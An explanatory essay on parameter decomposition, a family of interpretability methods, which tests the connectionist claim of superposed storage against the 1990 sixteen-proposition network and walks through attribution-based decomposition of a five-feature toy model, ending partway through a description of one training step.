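# Parameter decomposition as a test of whether a network's weights contain separable mechanisms

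## Storing many things in the same weights

Parameter decomposition is a family of methods for trying to split a trained neural network's weights into a sum of parts, each of which does a recognisable piece of the network's work. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that store what the network has learned. The methods come from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse engineer neural networks. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced one such method in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* and tried it on toy networks. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a descendant of it to a small language model with 67 million parameters.

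Connectionists, the cognitive scientists who modelled thinking with networks of simple units in the 1980s, held that a trained network stores everything it has learned in the same weights. Their view gives some reason to expect parameter decomposition to fail. If the strongest version of it is right, no part of the weights belongs to any one thing the network has learned, so there are no separable mechanisms to find. Researchers' attempts to decompose networks since January 2025 are therefore evidence about the connectionist claim, provided that the claim is first defined precisely.

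### Layers, parts and ablation

A network consists of layers. A layer takes in a list of numbers, its input activations, and turns them into another list, mostly by multiplying them by a matrix of weights. A layer with two inputs and two outputs has four weights:

```
2  1
1  2
```

Each output is a weighted sum of the inputs, with one row of weights per output. The input (1, 0) gives (2, 1), which is the left-hand column, and the input (1, 1) gives (3, 3). A network applies a simple nonlinear function between these multiplications. This is often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Without the nonlinear function, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single matrix.

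A network's parameter vector is a single list of all the weights in its matrices. It can be written in infinitely many ways as a sum of vectors of the same length, added entry by entry. A parameter component is one of the vectors in such a sum, proposed as one of the network's mechanisms.

The smallest useful building block for these sums is a rank-one matrix. It is built from a list of output numbers u and a list of input numbers v, and its entry in row i, column j is the i-th entry of u times the j-th entry of v. Applied to an input x, the matrix returns u multiplied by a single number, the dot product of v and x (the sum of the products of their matching entries). In the field's shorthand, it reads the direction v and writes the direction u. If x is at right angles to v, the dot product is zero, and so is the output. Bushnaq and colleagues call a rank-one piece of a single weight matrix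 a subcomponent, and they build parameter components by grouping subcomponents. They do this because a component with its own number for every weight in the network would take up as much memory as the network.

Ablating a part means removing it, wholly or partly, and running the network on what remains. Because the weights are a sum of parts, this can be done by multiplying the part by a number between 0 and 1, called a mask, and adding the parts up again. If the output on some input is the same for every value of the mask, the network was not using that part on that input. A separable mechanism is a part that does one job and can be removed without changing the output on inputs that do not require that job.

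### The connectionist claim

The standard source for the claim is *Parallel Distributed Processing* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986). Its opening chapter, *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, by McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton, contrasts the new models with older ones in which memory holds a copy of each pattern and recall fetches it. The new models store only connection strengths, or weights, which re-create a pattern when the right input arrives. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) explains that each connection strength therefore takes part in storing many patterns, so "it is impossible to point to a particular place" that holds the memory of a particular item.

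The philosopher Tim van Gelder later made this sharing of resources the definition of distributed representation. His dissertation, *Distributed Representation* (1989), identifies distribution with superposition, "multiple contents represented over the same space". In a 1991 analysis, quoted and discussed in the LibreTexts chapter *Local versus Distributed Representations*, he gave two cases for connectionist networks. One is several items represented as patterns of activity over the same units, and the other is "multiple different associations encoded in one set of weights". From here on, "superposed storage" refers to the second case.

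Interpretability researchers use a similar phrase, feature superposition, when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, as overlapping directions in its activations. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, describes this as representing "far more, totally unrelated objects than there are neurons". Superposed storage is instead a claim about the weights, which stay fixed once training ends, not the activations, which change with every input.

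### A memory built by addition

McClelland and colleagues illustrate superposed storage with a memory that links the sight of an object to its smell. Four units carry the visual pattern and four carry the smell, and every visual unit connects to every smell unit, which makes sixteen weights. In their example, the sight of a rose is the pattern (1, −1, −1, 1) and its smell is (−1, −1, 1, 1). Setting each weight to a quarter of the product of the activations at its two ends stores the pair. (The quarter gives the output the right size, since the dot product of the visual pattern with itself is 4.) The weights form a rank-one matrix, because each one is an output number times an input number, scaled by the same constant.

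The network can learn these weights through the Hebb rule, which the chapter adapts from the psychologist D. O. Hebb. Whenever the sight and the smell occur together, the rule changes each weight slightly, in proportion to the same product. Each occasion thus adds a small rank-one matrix to the existing weights.

The same sixteen weights can store a second pair. Let the sight of a grilled steak be (−1, 1, −1, 1) and its smell (−1, 1, 1, −1), and add the matrix for the steak to the matrix for the rose:

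```
        rose                        steak                    total
-.25  .25  .25 -.25          .25 -.25  .25 -.25          0   0  .5 -.5
-.25  .25  .25 -.25    +    -.25  .25 -.25  .25    =   -.5  .5   0   0
 .25 -.25 -.25  .25         -.25  .25 -.25  .25          0   0 -.5  .5
 .25 -.25 -.25  .25          .25 -.25  .25 -.25         .5 -.5   0   0
```

Every weight took part in storing both pairs. Half of the weights ended up at zero because one pair contributed 0.25 and the other −0.25, so inspecting one of those weights would not reveal that either pair had contributed to it. The sight of the rose still produces exactly the smell of the rose because the two visual patterns have a dot product of zero, which means the steak matrix returns zero for the rose and vice versa. McClelland and colleagues remark that the two sets of connections "do not interact at all".

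Whether the steak matrix contributes to the output depends on the input. If the third visual unit fails, so that the sight of the rose becomes (1, −1, 0, 1), the rose matrix returns the smell of the rose at three quarters of its strength. But the damaged pattern is no longer at right angles to the sight of the steak. Their dot product is −1, so the steak matrix adds −0.25 times the smell of the steak, and the output is (−0.5, −1, 0.5, 1). Every sign is still right, and connectionists liked this sort of tolerance to damage in these models.

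In a memory of this kind, the output for any stored input is its own partner plus a share of every other partner, with each share proportional to the overlap between the two inputs. Hinton and colleagues considered this overlap partly useful, because orthogonal patterns would prevent generalisation as well as all interference. In their example, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. If the pattern for gorillas resembles the pattern for chimpanzees, the change in the weights also raises the network's estimate that gorillas like onions. If the network then learns that gibbons and orangutans do not like onions, further changes link liking onions to the features that distinguish chimpanzees rather than to those all apes share.

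### One matrix, several ways to divide it

The rose and the steak come apart easily on paper because the example starts from the two matrices and then adds them. A trained network comes only as the total. Anyone who wants parts has to work backwards, and the total does not determine the answer. The four-weight layer from above is enough to show it. One way to divide it is

```
2  1      1.5  1.5       0.5 -0.5
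1  2   =  1.5  1.5   +  -0.5  0.5
```

Both parts have rank one. The part with four equal entries responds to the sum of the two input numbers, and the part with mixed signs responds to their difference. Another way is to split by columns:

```
2  1      2  0      0  1
1  2   =  1  0   +  0  2
```

Here is what each part contributes on four inputs:

| Input | Output of the layer | Sum part + difference part | Left column + right column |
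|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (3, 3) | (3, 3) + (0, 0) | (2, 1) + (1, 2) |
| (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (0, 0) + (1, −1) | (2, 1) + (−1, −2) |
| (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) + (0.5, −0.5) | (2, 1) + (0, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) + (−0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) + (1, 2) |

Suppose the layer only ever receives the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1). The sum part alone produces the output for the first, and the difference part alone produces it for the second, so one could delete the unused part each time without changing the output. Dividing the layer into columns would be a bad choice here, because both columns contribute on both inputs. Now suppose the layer has the same four weights but only ever receives (1, 0) and (0, 1). Columns become the good division, because only one column contributes on each input, while the sum and difference parts both contribute on both.

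So no procedure can find the right parts from the weights alone. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique that breaks a matrix into rank-one parts at right angles to each other, would return the sum part and the difference part in either case because it doesn't use the inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues offer it as an analogy for their own method, but note that they allow more parts than the rank of the matrix and look for parts with similar effects later in the network, including its nonlinear functions.

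A two-by-two matrix always divides cleanly between two inputs that are not multiples of each other. Each input has a rank-one part that gives the right output on that input and zero on the other, and the two parts add up to the matrix. The same is true of larger linear layers, as long as no stored input is a weighted sum of the others. A clean division of a linear layer with few inputs therefore follows from algebra and is not evidence that training organised the weights in any particular way.

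A third input takes the guarantee away. Let the layer receive (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A part that belonged to (1, 1) alone would have to return zero on both of the other inputs, and only a matrix full of zeros does that. The same argument disposes of a part for (1, 0) alone or for (0, 1) alone. The best that one can do with rank-one parts is to have one at work on two of the inputs and two at work on the remaining one. The columns achieve this, with both at work on (1, 1). But so does a rather odd-looking rival:

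```
2  1      2 -2      0  3
1  2   =  1 -1   +  0  3
```

On (1, 0) only the left part contributes, on (1, 1) only the right part does, and on (0, 1) both do. Counting the contributing parts gives a tie. The rival uses fewer parts on average if (0, 1) is rarer than (1, 1), but how often each input occurs is again a fact about the inputs.

### A weak and a strong reading

When Hinton and colleagues say that it is impossible to point to the place where an item is stored, they make two claims about superposed storage. The weaker claim is that each weight helps store many items. The stronger claim is that no part of the weights, however chosen, belongs to one item. They present the second as a consequence of the first, and they are right if a "place" has to be a set of individual connections. In the memory for roses and steaks, for example, no connection belongs to the rose alone.

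The inference fails if a part can be a term in a sum. The rose matrix and the steak matrix each have a value at all sixteen connections, so they overlap everywhere, which is all the weak reading requires. Yet each matrix belongs to one item, because removing the steak matrix removes only the network's memory of the smell of steak. Overlapping parts that add up to the weights are therefore compatible with the weak reading but would contradict the strong one. Van Gelder's account allows for this, since he pointed out, according to LibreTexts, that superposition comes in degrees and that measuring it depends on how one defines the resources. The two memories are completely superposed if the resources are single weights, but not superposed at all if the resources are directions in parameter space.

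Not everyone who described storage as distributed held the strong reading. McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton published an example whose parts separate perfectly, and they said so. They also allowed for specialisation on a larger scale. Hinton and colleagues placed distributed representations inside localised modules, a scheme they called "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". Their view is therefore consistent with one region of a network handling something quite different from another. The strong reading did have defenders, including Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), who asserted it of a small network they had trained to judge propositions.

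Whether the strong reading holds depends on what counts as an "item". The layer with three inputs supports it if the items are the inputs, because no part of the layer belongs to any one input. But the layer's columns do separate jobs. One handles the first number in each input, the other handles the second, and the input (1, 1) uses both. The onion example is similar, because the network's information about chimpanzees lies partly in connections from the pattern that all apes share and partly in connections from the rest of the chimpanzee pattern. A network's weights might therefore divide into separable mechanisms even if no mechanism holds a single fact. This would refute the view that the weights have no separable parts, but not the narrower view that they have no separate part for each fact.

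A network's behaviour alone cannot show which reading is true of it. In *Superpositional connectionism*, the philosopher Andy Clark made the related point that one has to consider the scheme of representation beneath a network's input-output behaviour, and that the effects of superposed storage are clearest when the network later learns something else. A more direct approach is to remove part of the network.

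Cognitive scientists removed units from networks long before anyone removed parts of weights, and they disagreed about what the resulting deficits meant. According to a LibreTexts summary of her 1994 argument, the neuropsychologist Martha Farah showed that damaged distributed networks can lose one ability and keep another, much as some patients with brain injuries do. She concluded that a specific deficit does not prove that the network had a local part for the lost ability. Medler, Dawson and Kingstone responded in 2005 with a network trained on a logic problem. They first worked out what each of its 16 hidden units did, then removed the units one at a time. Removing units with more local functions caused deeper and more specific deficits. Together, the two results suggest that in any kind of ablation, a deficit after removing one part is weak evidence that the part is separable, but the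 evidence is better if there is an independent account of what the part does.

### What the methods look for

Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a typical network does not use all of its mechanisms on every input, or at least not all to the same extent, since otherwise it would have no separable parts to find. The assumption has some support, because weights contribute nothing when they read a direction orthogonal to the current activations or feed a ReLU whose output is zero. This shows that some weights are idle on some inputs, but not that the idle weights fall into the same groups each time, as a mechanism would require. The researchers concede in a footnote that one has to accept "philosophically" that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

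A matrix can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways, so parameter decomposition needs criteria for which sums count. Bushnaq and colleagues set four, three of which are parameter-faithfulness, minimality and simplicity. Components are parameter-faithful if they add up to the network's own weights. Without this requirement, one could invent a set of parts that imitates the network's behaviour but has nothing to do with how the network produces it. Components are minimal if the output on any input depends on as few of them as possible. Treating the entire parameter vector as a single component would satisfy minimality trivially, because every input would then need only one component. Each component must therefore also be simple, meaning that it involves as little computational machinery as possible. The simplest nonzero matrices have rank one.

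The remaining requirement, mechanistic faithfulness, is that removing any combination of the unneeded components must preserve the output. Removing them all together is not a sufficient test. If we add a large matrix Q and its negative, −Q, to the list of components, the total is unchanged and removing both has no effect, but removing Q alone could ruin the output. Q and −Q only cancel each other, whereas the steak matrix is inactive when the rose appears.

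A network's weights could be a sum of parts that meets all four demands even if every weight serves many purposes. Such a sum would be hard to reconcile with the view that the weights have no separable parts, because if that view were right, we would expect any faithful sum to use most of its parts on most inputs. The question for a given trained network is therefore whether its weights are a sum of simple parts, only a few of which are needed for each input it actually receives.

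## The sixteen-proposition network of 1990

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) defended the strong reading of superposed storage with a network that sorts true statements about dogs, cats and fish from false ones. They argued that if human memory works like this network, beliefs do not exist. Their claim about storage is specific enough to turn into a prediction about weights. They also printed the network's input codes, which can be used to work out some of what a decomposition could find.

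### Dogs, cats and fish

Network A had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, there are 64 weights into the hidden layer and four out of it. Each hidden unit and the output unit also has a bias, a learned number that the unit adds to its input, for a total of 73 learned numbers.

Each proposition enters the network as sixteen ones and zeros. The first eight digits stand for the animal and the last eight for the attribute:

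```
dogs  11000011     fur    00001111     scales  00110000
cats  11001100     paws   00110011     fins    00001100
fish  11110000     legs   00111100     gills   00000011
                   fleas  00111111
```

"Dogs have fur" is therefore 11000011 00001111. Three animals and seven attributes allow 21 propositions. The training set contained 16 of them, ten true and six false (a dash marks a proposition left out):

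| | scales | fins | gills | fur | paws | legs | fleas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | false | false | – | true | true | true | true |
| Cats | – | false | false | true | true | – | true |
| Fish | true | true | true | – | – | false | false |

Ramsey and colleagues trained the network with back-propagation, the standard algorithm for adjusting weights and biases to reduce errors. They stopped when every true proposition gave an output above 0.9 and every false one below 0.1. The network then gave the right output for two propositions outside the training set, true for "Cats have legs" and false for "Cats have scales". They trained a second network, B, in the same way on those sixteen propositions plus "Fish have eggs", whose code is 11110000 11001000.

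### The argument about belief

Their target was the everyday view that beliefs are "functionally discrete". On this view, a person can gain or lose a single belief. Henry, for example, wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. One belief can also help to produce an action or an inference while another, equally relevant belief plays no part. In their example, Inspector Clouseau believes that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train is out of service. The butler claims to have stayed at the hotel and come back on the train. Clouseau could infer from either belief that the butler is lying, and people ordinarily assume that there is a fact about which one he used.

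Some older models of memory do have discrete storage. In a semantic network, a diagram of labelled nodes and links, each proposition has a node of its own. One can delete the node without disturbing the others, and one can check whether a search through the network ever reached it. Ramsey and colleagues argued that Network A has nothing like this:

1. Common sense treats beliefs as functionally discrete states that have a content and cause behaviour.
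2. In Network A, many weights, biases and hidden units play a role in every answer, and each of them helps to encode many propositions.
3. No distinct part of the network therefore represents any one proposition, and it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of a particular proposition caused an output.
4. If the best account of human memory is a network of this kind, nothing in memory fits the everyday notion of a belief, so beliefs don't exist, just as phlogiston doesn't.

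The thesis is conditional, and they took no position on whether human memory works this way. It covers only networks that researchers intend as psychological theories, not as accounts of how the brain implements some other theory. Stich, one of the three, later gave up on the last step, writing in *Do True Believers Exist?* that the claim that there are no beliefs probably has no determinate truth conditions.

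Network B was meant to make the third step more vivid. In a semantic network, it would be easy to find whatever encodes the extra proposition. But the differences between A and B are "many and widespread", and Ramsey and colleagues said that they do not line up with individual propositions. This comparison is weak evidence because training normally starts from random weights, so two networks trained on exactly the same sixteen propositions could also differ almost everywhere.

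### Where the replies disagree

Some critics suggested that the network might store its propositions discretely in a way nobody had noticed. A word processor can scatter the pieces of a sentence across a computer's memory, which makes the sentence hard to locate by looking at the memory. Yet anyone who understood the system could erase that sentence and leave the rest alone. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that Network A might contain a covert encoding like this, and that finding one would leave their argument "seriously undermined", but they thought critics had to show that such an encoding was likely. Nobody had a method for looking for one in 1990, and parameter decomposition is an attempt at such a method.

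Another suggestion was that beliefs are patterns of activation. "Dogs have fur" sets the four hidden units to 21, 75, 73 and 12 (apparently percentages), and every other proposition has its own pattern. Ramsey and colleagues replied that people hold beliefs for years without using them, whereas a pattern of activation lasts only as long as its input. Critics then proposed that a belief is the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues answered that these dispositions cannot act separately, because there is no obvious sense in which the disposition to respond to one proposition does or does not play a role in the response to another.

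Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, disputed the inference from shared weights to shared causal roles. They read the 1990 argument as assuming that if the nodes and connections encoding one representation are active, every other representation they encode is active too. They offered a counterexample, which Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, describes as a very simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single representation even though it has no location of its own.

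The memory for roses and steaks supports the same point, since its two matrices share every connection but only one is active at a time. A defender of the 1990 argument could respond that the two discrete matrices are not really distributed, and that the distributed storage in single connections is not discrete. This response works only if a term in a sum does not count as a part of the network. In any case, Forster and Saidel needed just one example to refute a general principle, and their example does not settle whether Network A is another counterexample.

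According to Stich, the philosopher Andy Clark proposed that a belief caused an action if the agent would not have acted without it. Someone who sees a car crash and dials 999 would not have dialled without believing there had been a crash, but would still have dialled without believing that cats have fur. This test can give an answer even if beliefs are not stored as separate parts and storage is, in Clark's phrase, "inextricably mushy". Stich objected that the test fails when either of two beliefs would have been enough. Suppose Clouseau drew a conclusion from his belief about the train. Without that belief, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and drawn the same conclusion, so the test would wrongly imply that the belief about the train was not a cause.

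Ablation has the same difficulty because it applies a version of Clark's test to weights. If either of two parts is enough to produce an output, removing only one doesn't change the output. Removing both does, so treating both as unneeded would violate mechanistic faithfulness. But a method that keeps as few parts as possible would keep one and treat the other as unneeded, even if the other part produced the output in the intact network.

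Egan accepted that many distributed networks have no discrete part for each proposition, but denied that a representation has to be a discrete part to cause anything. She compared representations to the gene for sickle cell anaemia, which has a distinct role in molecular genetics even though the chemical structures that realise it may have no distinct role in biochemistry. A successful decomposition of Network A would count against Ramsey and colleagues by their own admission. A failed one would not count against Egan's view, and would count against Clark's only if it also undermined his counterfactuals.

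The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the dispute "still controversial" and records a further objection, that networks that pass activity in only one direction are too weak to explain short-term memory and are therefore poor evidence about minds. On a similar question about language models, Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that they can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it in 1990, although Davies denied that neural networks could.

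### The prediction

Let W be the list of all the weights in Network A, with the biases left as they are. Discrete storage of the sixteen propositions would mean that W is a sum of the form

```
W = S + P1 + P2 + ... + P16
```

where P1 is the part for "Dogs have fur", P2 is the part for "Dogs have paws", and so on. S is whatever the answers share. Ramsey and colleagues leave room for S, since they accept that nobody could believe that the car keys are in the refrigerator without knowing anything about cars, keys or refrigerators.

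The network should then still give the right output for "Dogs have fur" after we remove P2 to P16, wholly or partly and in any combination. If we remove only P1, it should lose "Dogs have fur" and keep the other fifteen propositions. The same should hold for each of the other propositions. If the 1990 argument is right, no such sum exists.

Without the second condition, one could pass the test by putting all the weights into S and making the sixteen parts zero.

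The same sum must also work for all sixteen propositions, because the weights can always be divided in a way that looks suitable for any single one. Suppose another network of the same size is trained on the other fifteen propositions and has weights and biases U. The original network can then be written as U plus the difference, with biases included in the sum for this example. Removing the difference leaves a network that gets those fifteen right. It may also get the sixteenth right, just as Network A classified "Cats have legs" as true without training on it. If a network can derive a proposition from what it learned about others, it may have no separate memory of that proposition that could be removed.

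An ablated network can also give right answers by accident. The network has a single output and ten of the sixteen propositions are true, so a network that classified every proposition as true would be right about ten of them. A convincing test of a decomposition would have to show that the answers to both true and false propositions depend on the parts in the predicted way, and it would have to compare the actual output values as well as the true-or-false classifications.

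### Sixteen strings, six signals

The input code makes a separate part for each proposition hard to obtain. In the sixteen training strings the digits come in equal pairs. The first pair is always 11 for the animal and 00 for the attribute, so only six pairs vary: one for each animal and three for the attribute. The sixteen strings therefore span only six dimensions, and they are tied together by sums such as this one, which holds digit by digit:

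```
Dogs have fur = Cats have fur + Dogs have fins - Cats have fins
```

If a part of the input weights returns zero for the three propositions on the right, it must also return zero for "Dogs have fur". Each of the sixteen propositions is a weighted sum of others in this way, so no part of the input weights, whatever its rank, can return a nonzero value for only one proposition. A rank-one part that responds to any of the sixteen responds to at least five, and it responds to exactly five only if it responds only to cats or only to fish.

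This does not quite prove the prediction. A part can contribute to the hidden units with little effect on the output, especially if those units have the S-shaped response usual at the time, which flattens at both ends. There could still be a part whose removal shifts one output a lot and the other fifteen slightly. But all sixteen propositions pass through the same four hidden units, so a change that helps isolate one tends to move the rest. Several removals that are harmless individually could also together push a hidden unit out of its flat range.

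Training had no need to keep the propositions apart, because one simple rule gives all sixteen answers. Count how many of the attribute's three varying pairs are on, and add 2 if the animal is a fish. The proposition is true if the score is 2 or 3:

| Score | Propositions | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dogs or cats with scales, fins or gills | false |
| 2 | Dogs or cats with fur, paws or legs | true |
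| 3 | Dogs or cats with fleas; fish with scales, fins or gills | true |
| 4 | Fish with fur, paws or legs | false |
| 5 | Fish with fleas | false |

Two hidden units can implement this rule. One switches on when the score passes 1.5 and the other when it passes 3.5, and the output is "true" when only the first is on. Both units read the same direction of the input, so the input weight matrix has rank one. The rule also gives the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales". It is unknown whether Network A learned a similar rule.

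Ablating the whole rank-one matrix in a network built this way would set every score to zero. The network would then reject every proposition, so it would still answer all six false ones correctly. At half strength, the score for "Fish have legs" would drop from 4 to 2 and the network would wrongly accept it, which shows why ablation tests need to include partial removal. The network would reject the four false propositions about dogs and cats however much of the matrix was removed, but this doesn't mean they are stored elsewhere, because rejection is the network's default answer.

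One could also split the matrix into finer rank-one parts, one for fish and one for each of the three attribute pairs. Each part would be inactive on some propositions, but none would be specific to a single proposition, so Ramsey and colleagues would still be right about beliefs.

Network B differs because of how its extra proposition is coded. As printed, the code for "Fish have eggs" switches on the ninth and tenth input units, which are off in the other sixteen strings. The eight weights from those two units to the hidden layer therefore have an effect only when the network receives "Fish have eggs", and deleting them would not change the other sixteen answers. This contradicts the statement that each weight in the network carries information about many propositions, and it at least partly answers a question that Ramsey and colleagues called senseless.

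This exception is small because it comes from the choice of code, not from anything the network learned. The eight weights would also respond to "Dogs have eggs", so they are tied more to the attribute than to the proposition. Without them, the network might still classify "Fish have eggs" as true, because the remaining digits still encode "fish" and include half of the code for fins.

The prediction about Network A should be treated as untested, because Braun and colleagues and Bushnaq and colleagues developed their methods on other networks. A test would require little computing, and the 1990 paper provides all the codes and training targets. The test should use many copies of the network trained from different starting weights, because one copy might learn to compute a single score while another spreads the computation across all four hidden units. Decomposing one would then reveal little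 about the other.

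## Attribution-based decomposition of a five-feature toy network

Braun and colleagues called their method attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). The smallest network they tried it on has ten weights and five biases, and its only task is to copy its input. This is hard because the five input numbers have to pass through a layer that holds only two.

### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues designed the network for *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study of feature superposition. It computes

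```
x-hat = ReLU(W^T W x + b)
```

Here x is the list of five input numbers, or features, and x-hat is the network's copy of x. The matrix W has two rows and five columns and turns the input into two hidden activations. Its transpose W^T, W with rows and columns swapped, turns those activations back into five numbers. The network then adds a bias to each number and applies the ReLU.

In the APD experiments, each feature was zero 95% of the time and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. If the features vary independently, about 77% of inputs have no active features, 20% have one and 2% have more than one.

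Each column of W is the direction in the hidden layer that represents one feature. A network could represent two features at right angles and ignore the other three. If it represents more features than the layer has dimensions, their directions have to overlap, as *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) explains for the same model. When features are rare enough, the trained network often represents all five, with their directions 72 degrees apart in a regular pentagon. Elhage and colleagues found some of this geometry almost "too elegant to be true" and suspected it was partly a quirk of the toy model.

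Suppose that the columns form a regular pentagon and have length 1, and that only the first feature is active, at full strength. Before the biases, the five outputs are

```
1   0.31   -0.81   -0.81   0.31
```

The 1 is correct, and the other four numbers are interference caused by the overlap between the first direction and the rest. A bias of −0.31 on every output leaves none of the four above zero, so the ReLU sets them to zero and the network returns (0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0). A trained network can make up for the drop from 1 to 0.69 with longer columns.

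Interference also arises between active features. *Math for AI safety* (2026) works through the case of two neighbouring features at full strength, where each of their outputs is 1.31 before the bias and 1 after it. The network fails when the two active features are not neighbours. With the first and third at full strength, it returns (0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0), which misses both features and gives a positive output for one that is absent. Such errors are tolerable because they are rare.

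### One column per feature

Braun and colleagues took the network's ground-truth mechanisms to be five matrices, each of which is W with all but one column set to zero:

```
W = [w1 w2 w3 w4 w5]
  = [w1 0 0 0 0] + [0 w2 0 0 0] + ... + [0 0 0 0 w5]
```

The five matrices add up to W. Each has rank one because it maps a single input number to a single hidden direction. Each mechanism also includes the bias for its feature, but APD keeps all the biases together in one component that is always active.

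The network needs only one of these matrices when only one feature is active. Suppose again that it is the first. The other four columns multiply zeros on the way into the hidden layer, so removing them there changes nothing, and this would hold for any matrix. On the way out, the same four columns produce the 0.31s and the −0.81s, and removing them replaces these numbers with zeros. But the bias and the ReLU turn both the interference and the zeros into an output of zero, so the network returns (0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0) either way. Partial removal doesn't change the output either, because it only brings the interference closer to zero. Without the ReLU, all four of the other outputs would change. The columns are therefore separable partly because training produced directions and biases that keep the interference below the threshold.

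The argument fails on some inputs. When the first and third features are both at full strength, the second column produces the mistaken 0.31, so removing that column changes the output even though the second feature is absent. In the idealised pentagon, this happens when the strengths of two non-neighbouring features add up to more than 1, as they do in about one in forty non-blank inputs. The five matrices are therefore a very good but inexact approximation to separable mechanisms.

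Singular value decomposition cannot find these five parts. Its parts must be at right angles to each other, and a two-dimensional hidden layer has room for only two such directions, so it returns at most two parts. When the feature directions form a regular pentagon, each of those two parts responds to at least four of the five features. Five rank-one matrices, such as those formed from the columns of W, can add up to a rank-two matrix only if their directions overlap.

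### Mechanisms as vectors of weights

Most earlier work split activations, not weights. Its main tool, sparse dictionary learning, finds a large set of directions and rebuilds the activations on each input from only a few of them. Braun and colleagues objected that this describes the results of a network's computations but not which weights perform them. They also noted that a larger dictionary finds ever finer directions, and each new direction adds connections to explain, even if the layer computes something very simple.

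Braun and colleagues looked for mechanisms in parameter space because a network's parameter vector contains everything the network learns in training. A mechanism should do less than the whole network but more than nothing, and parameter space includes both extremes, the network's own vector and a vector of zeros. A vector can also have entries in many neurons and several layers. They contend that if a network has stored the fact that the sky is blue, a single vector in parameter space implements that knowledge, however spread out its entries are.

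This strong assumption, which they called parameter linearity, is that mechanisms combine in the weights by addition, at least approximately. They regarded whether it holds beyond toy networks as an empirical question. They had some reason for optimism, because theoretical schemes for packing many computations into few neurons do combine them by addition.

### Counting bits

There are infinitely many ways to split a network's weights. Braun and colleagues chose among them using the minimum description length principle, which states that the best description of data is the shortest. They applied it to the parts of the network that are active on each input.

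Suppose a network has 128 rank-one components, and recording each one's contribution to an output takes 8 bits. Listing all the contributions takes 128 × 8 = 1,024 bits. If only two components contribute, we can list just those two. Each needs 7 bits to identify it among the 128 and 8 bits for its contribution, so the shorter list takes 2 × (7 + 8) = 30 bits.

If the same two components always contribute together, merging them into one component of rank two removes the need for a second name and shortens the description to 7 + 16 = 23 bits. But if the network often uses one without the other, merging makes the description longer on average, because each of those inputs then takes 23 bits instead of 15. With these numbers, merging shortens the average description if the network uses both components on more than 8/15 of the inputs on which it uses either.

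The general formula for the cost of an input x is

```
bits(x) = sum over active components of [ log2(C) + α × total rank ]
```

where C is the number of components and α is the number of bits per contribution. In practice, α sets how finely the method divides the network. If it is very large, every component ends up with rank one. If it is zero, all of them merge back into the original network. Bushnaq and colleagues later used the same principle to decide which subcomponents to group together.

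The formula yields two of APD's criteria, minimality (fewer active components) and simplicity (lower total rank of those components). The third, parameter-faithfulness, has to be added separately.

### Three losses

Neither a count of components nor a rank changes smoothly as the weights change, so gradient descent, which improves numbers by small steps, cannot reduce them directly. APD uses smooth substitutes. It begins with random components and adjusts them to reduce a weighted sum of three losses:

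```
faithfulness = mean over all weights of (θ* - sum of all P_c)²
minimality   = D( f(x, θ*), f(x, κ(x)) )
simplicity   = sum of |λ|^p over the singular values λ
               of all matrices in the active components
total        = faithfulness + β × minimality + α × simplicity
```

The original network has weights θ*, P_c is component c, and f(x, θ) is the network's output on input x with weights θ. For each input, κ(x) is the sum of the few components that APD has selected as active. The function D measures the distance between two outputs, for example by their mean squared difference. The minimality loss is therefore small when the active components alone can reproduce the original output.

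A matrix's singular values are the sizes of the rank-one parts that singular value decomposition finds in it, and its rank is the number of nonzero singular values. The simplicity loss raises each singular value to the power p and adds the results, which gives a power of the Schatten norm. A matrix with singular values 1 and 1 has the same sum of squared entries as one with singular values 1.41 and 0, but with p = 1 the loss is 2 for the first and 1.41 for the second. Smaller values of p widen the gap. Unlike the rank, the loss also falls when a component is scaled down.

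To select the active components, APD estimates how much each one matters to the output. Measuring this exactly would require running the network with every combination of components removed. APD instead computes an attribution:

```
A_c(x) = square root of the mean, over all outputs o, of
         ( sum over weights i of  ∂f_o/∂θ_i × P_c,i )²
```

The derivative ∂f_o/∂θ_i is the rate at which output o changes as weight i changes. Multiplying it by the component's value at weight i and summing over all weights gives a linear estimate of the component's contribution to that output.

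The estimate can be far off. In the pentagon with only the first feature active, removing the first column lowers the output by 0.69, but the straight-line estimate is 2, mainly because the output depends on the square of the column's length. The estimates for the other four columns are correctly zero. The error is harmless here because APD uses attributions only to rank the components. It could matter in a language model, where attention may be so concentrated on one word that changing the weights slightly has almost no effect but removing them completely has a large one. Braun and colleagues expected to need a better estimate for such networks.

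APD also does not check mechanistic faithfulness, because it runs the network only with all the inactive components fully removed, not with every combination of them partly removed. Attributions partly compensate for this. A large matrix Q and its negative −Q always have equal attributions, so if removing Q alone would change the output, both will usually rank high and neither will be treated as inactive.

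### One step of training

For the network with five features, one step went as follows:

1. Run the original network and the current sum of the components on the same batch of 2,048 random inputs, and compute the derivatives of the sum's five outputs with respect to its weights. (For other networks, APD takes the derivatives from the original network.)
2. Compute the attribution of every component on every input.
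3. Rank these attributions across the whole batch and select the top 432. This is an average of k = 0.211 components per input, so a blank input can have none and an input with two features can have two.
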